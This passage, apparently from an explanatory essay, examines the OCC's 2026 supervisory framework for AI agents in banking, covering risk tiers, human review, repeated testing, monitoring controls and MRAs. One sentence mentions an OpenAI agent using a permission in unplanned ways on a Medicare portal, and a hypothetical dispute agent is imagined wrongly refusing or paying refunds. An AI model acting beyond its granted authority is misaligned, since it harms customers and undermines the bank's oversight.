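| 1: Critical | Acts directly, at least partly on its own; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing payments held for suspected fraud, market access |
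| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts, help with internal changes to code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
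| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; takes no direct action; people stay in full control | Office productivity tools, code assistance, answering employees' general questions |

The dispute agent could belong in any of the top three tiers. If it only summarises a case for an employee who decides, it resembles the examples in tier 3. If it writes to customers itself, it moves to tier 2, and if it pays refunds without approval, it resembles the autonomous payment agent in tier 1. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a change in an agent's authority or access can alter its risk even when the model stays the same.

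Sophistication still affects how well a bank can estimate the risk. A programmer can list every circumstance in which the rules-based agent will make a payment, but a language model with the same permission might use it in ways nobody planned, much as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare portal. The OCC's tiers partly account for this, since Steptoe lists explainability and autonomy among the seven factors behind them. The others are the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, the sensitivity of the data, and provenance, which includes whether the system comes from an outside supplier.

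The framework has no formula for combining these factors. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, it also doesn't assign a fixed set of controls to each tier. Two examiners could therefore put the same agent in different tiers, or agree on the tier and recommend different controls.

### Human review and repeated testing

The tiers depend heavily on whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop approves each output or action before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system and can step in. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and notes that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

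The label means little if the reviewer has no time to think. An employee who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds to read each complaint and decide. Crowell & Moring quote the framework's warning against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click", and the OCC wants reviewers to have the knowledge, information and authority to reject what the system proposes. A bank could test its reviewers by planting bad decisions among the real ones, as Utah could with its reviewing doctors.

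The OCC also doubts that a bank can validate these systems once and then rely on the result, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. A regression gives the same answer every time, so one test per case is enough. If the dispute agent mishandles a case on 5% of its attempts, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Twenty runs will miss it 36% of the time, and the bank would need 59 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Small changes in a customer's wording can also change the output, so the bank would need to test variations of each case too.

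Steptoe also says that a single test may not be enough, because models are updated, prompts change and suppliers make changes. A bank would probably need a contract that requires the supplier to announce its changes, so that the bank knows when to test again.

An agent can also stay online and respond quickly while making mistakes. Ordinary computer monitoring looks for outages and break-ins, so it may miss them. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the framework therefore suggests restricted permissions, rate limits, circuit breakers and ways to suspend an agent. These controls would contain some failures better than others. A daily cap on refunds would limit the loss if the dispute agent started paying everyone, but it wouldn't help customers if the agent started refusing everyone.

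A bank that discovers the second failure has to find the affected customers and remedy the harm. It can pay the refunds late, but some customers may already have missed other bills because they didn't have the money. To find everyone affected, the bank needs a record of what the agent read, which tools it called and who approved the result. An agent could be easier to supervise than an employee in this respect, because software can log every step it takes, which people rarely do.

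Some agents that deal with a bank work for its customers. If a customer gives an agent access to an account and the agent sends money to the wrong person, it may be unclear whether the customer authorised the payment. Crowell & Moring say giving the agent access does not settle the question under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. The answer depends on the customer's instructions, the method of access, who runs the agent and the circumstances. The bank's own dispute agent might have to decide such a case without seeing the customer's instructions.

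### What an examiner can require

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank never tested its dispute agent properly. Examiners usually make a bank fix a serious weakness by issuing a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). The OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint rule on MRAs in August, and it took effect on 2 November, two days before the OCC published its framework.

According to Crowell & Moring, the new standards require an MRA to be based on either a violation of a banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. Failing to follow the framework is not enough, nor is the possibility of a future violation. Examiners can act before any loss occurs if the financial risk is large enough, which may be adequate for an agent that makes large payments. But an agent that wrongly refuses $50 refunds could harm thousands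 of people without threatening the bank's finances, so examiners might be unable to issue an MRA until the bank had broken a law.

Examiners can raise their concerns without an MRA, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says they may refer to the framework in future examinations. All three federal agencies were already questioning banks about their AI controls before the framework came out, according to an October Reuters report that Crowell & Moring cite. State supervisors had published their own framework for examiners in September.

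The agencies also promised in April to issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 13 November, so the agencies had apparently not issued it by then. It does list proposed guidance on suppliers, which the OCC opened for comment in September. Many banks buy their AI from outside companies, so that guidance could affect agents as much as a document about AI would.

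### Flexible guidance or a standard

Participants in a May roundtable organised by FSOC, a council of US financial regulators, asked for principles that do not depend on a particular technology and for regulators to clarify their expectations (*AI Roundtable Readout*, 2026). These requests are hard to satisfy together, because the more precisely a regulator describes what it expects, the sooner a new product may make the description obsolete.

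The argument for flexibility about technique is strong. A rule written in 2011 that required reviewers to explain every coefficient would have excluded neural networks that later proved good at detecting fraud. A rule today that required a person to approve every action might lead people to approve thousands of actions in a hurry. Banks also differ, and an agent that drafts letters at a small local bank does not need the same controls as an agent that trades for a large bank. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly, which is easier to do with guidance than with a binding rule.

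Critics answer that nobody has told banks how much testing is enough, so banks still have to decide for themselves. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), made this complaint about the April guidance and said it left bankers to sort out agents on their own. The article cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That increase probably started from a very small number, since few companies used generative AI in 2021, but liability is still uncertain.

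The November framework only partly answers the complaint. It gives banks a much better idea of what examiners might ask, but Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, with things a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Cautious banks will probably treat these suggestions as requirements, since several law firms already advise clients to compare their controls with them. The guidance may have the least effect on careless banks, which need it most, because they can ignore it without consequences until they break a law or take a large enough financial risk.

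Other countries have kept generative AI within their general guidance. India's central bank issued final guidance on 3 December that covers both generative AI and agents. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that the guidance requires human oversight and output checks for such systems. Banks that cannot see inside a supplier's model may validate it in other ways, such as testing its outputs against preset benchmarks, but they remain accountable for the results. The FINOS contributor notes that the UK's model risk principles still apply and considers them stronger than the US approach.

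Singapore's central bank also included generative AI and agents in the guidelines it proposed in November 2025. It wanted institutions to rank each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The OCC puts less emphasis on complexity, but the difference may be small in practice, because explainability is one of the OCC's factors and complex systems are usually harder to explain.

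US supervisors could set a firmer standard without prescribing a technique. They could require any bank whose agent refuses refunds to measure how often it does so wrongly, by having people review a random sample of its decisions. The bank would also have to be able to identify and compensate everyone affected. These requirements would still apply if the bank changed models. The hard part would be choosing an acceptable error rate, since few banks are likely to know how often their own staff wrongly refuse refunds.
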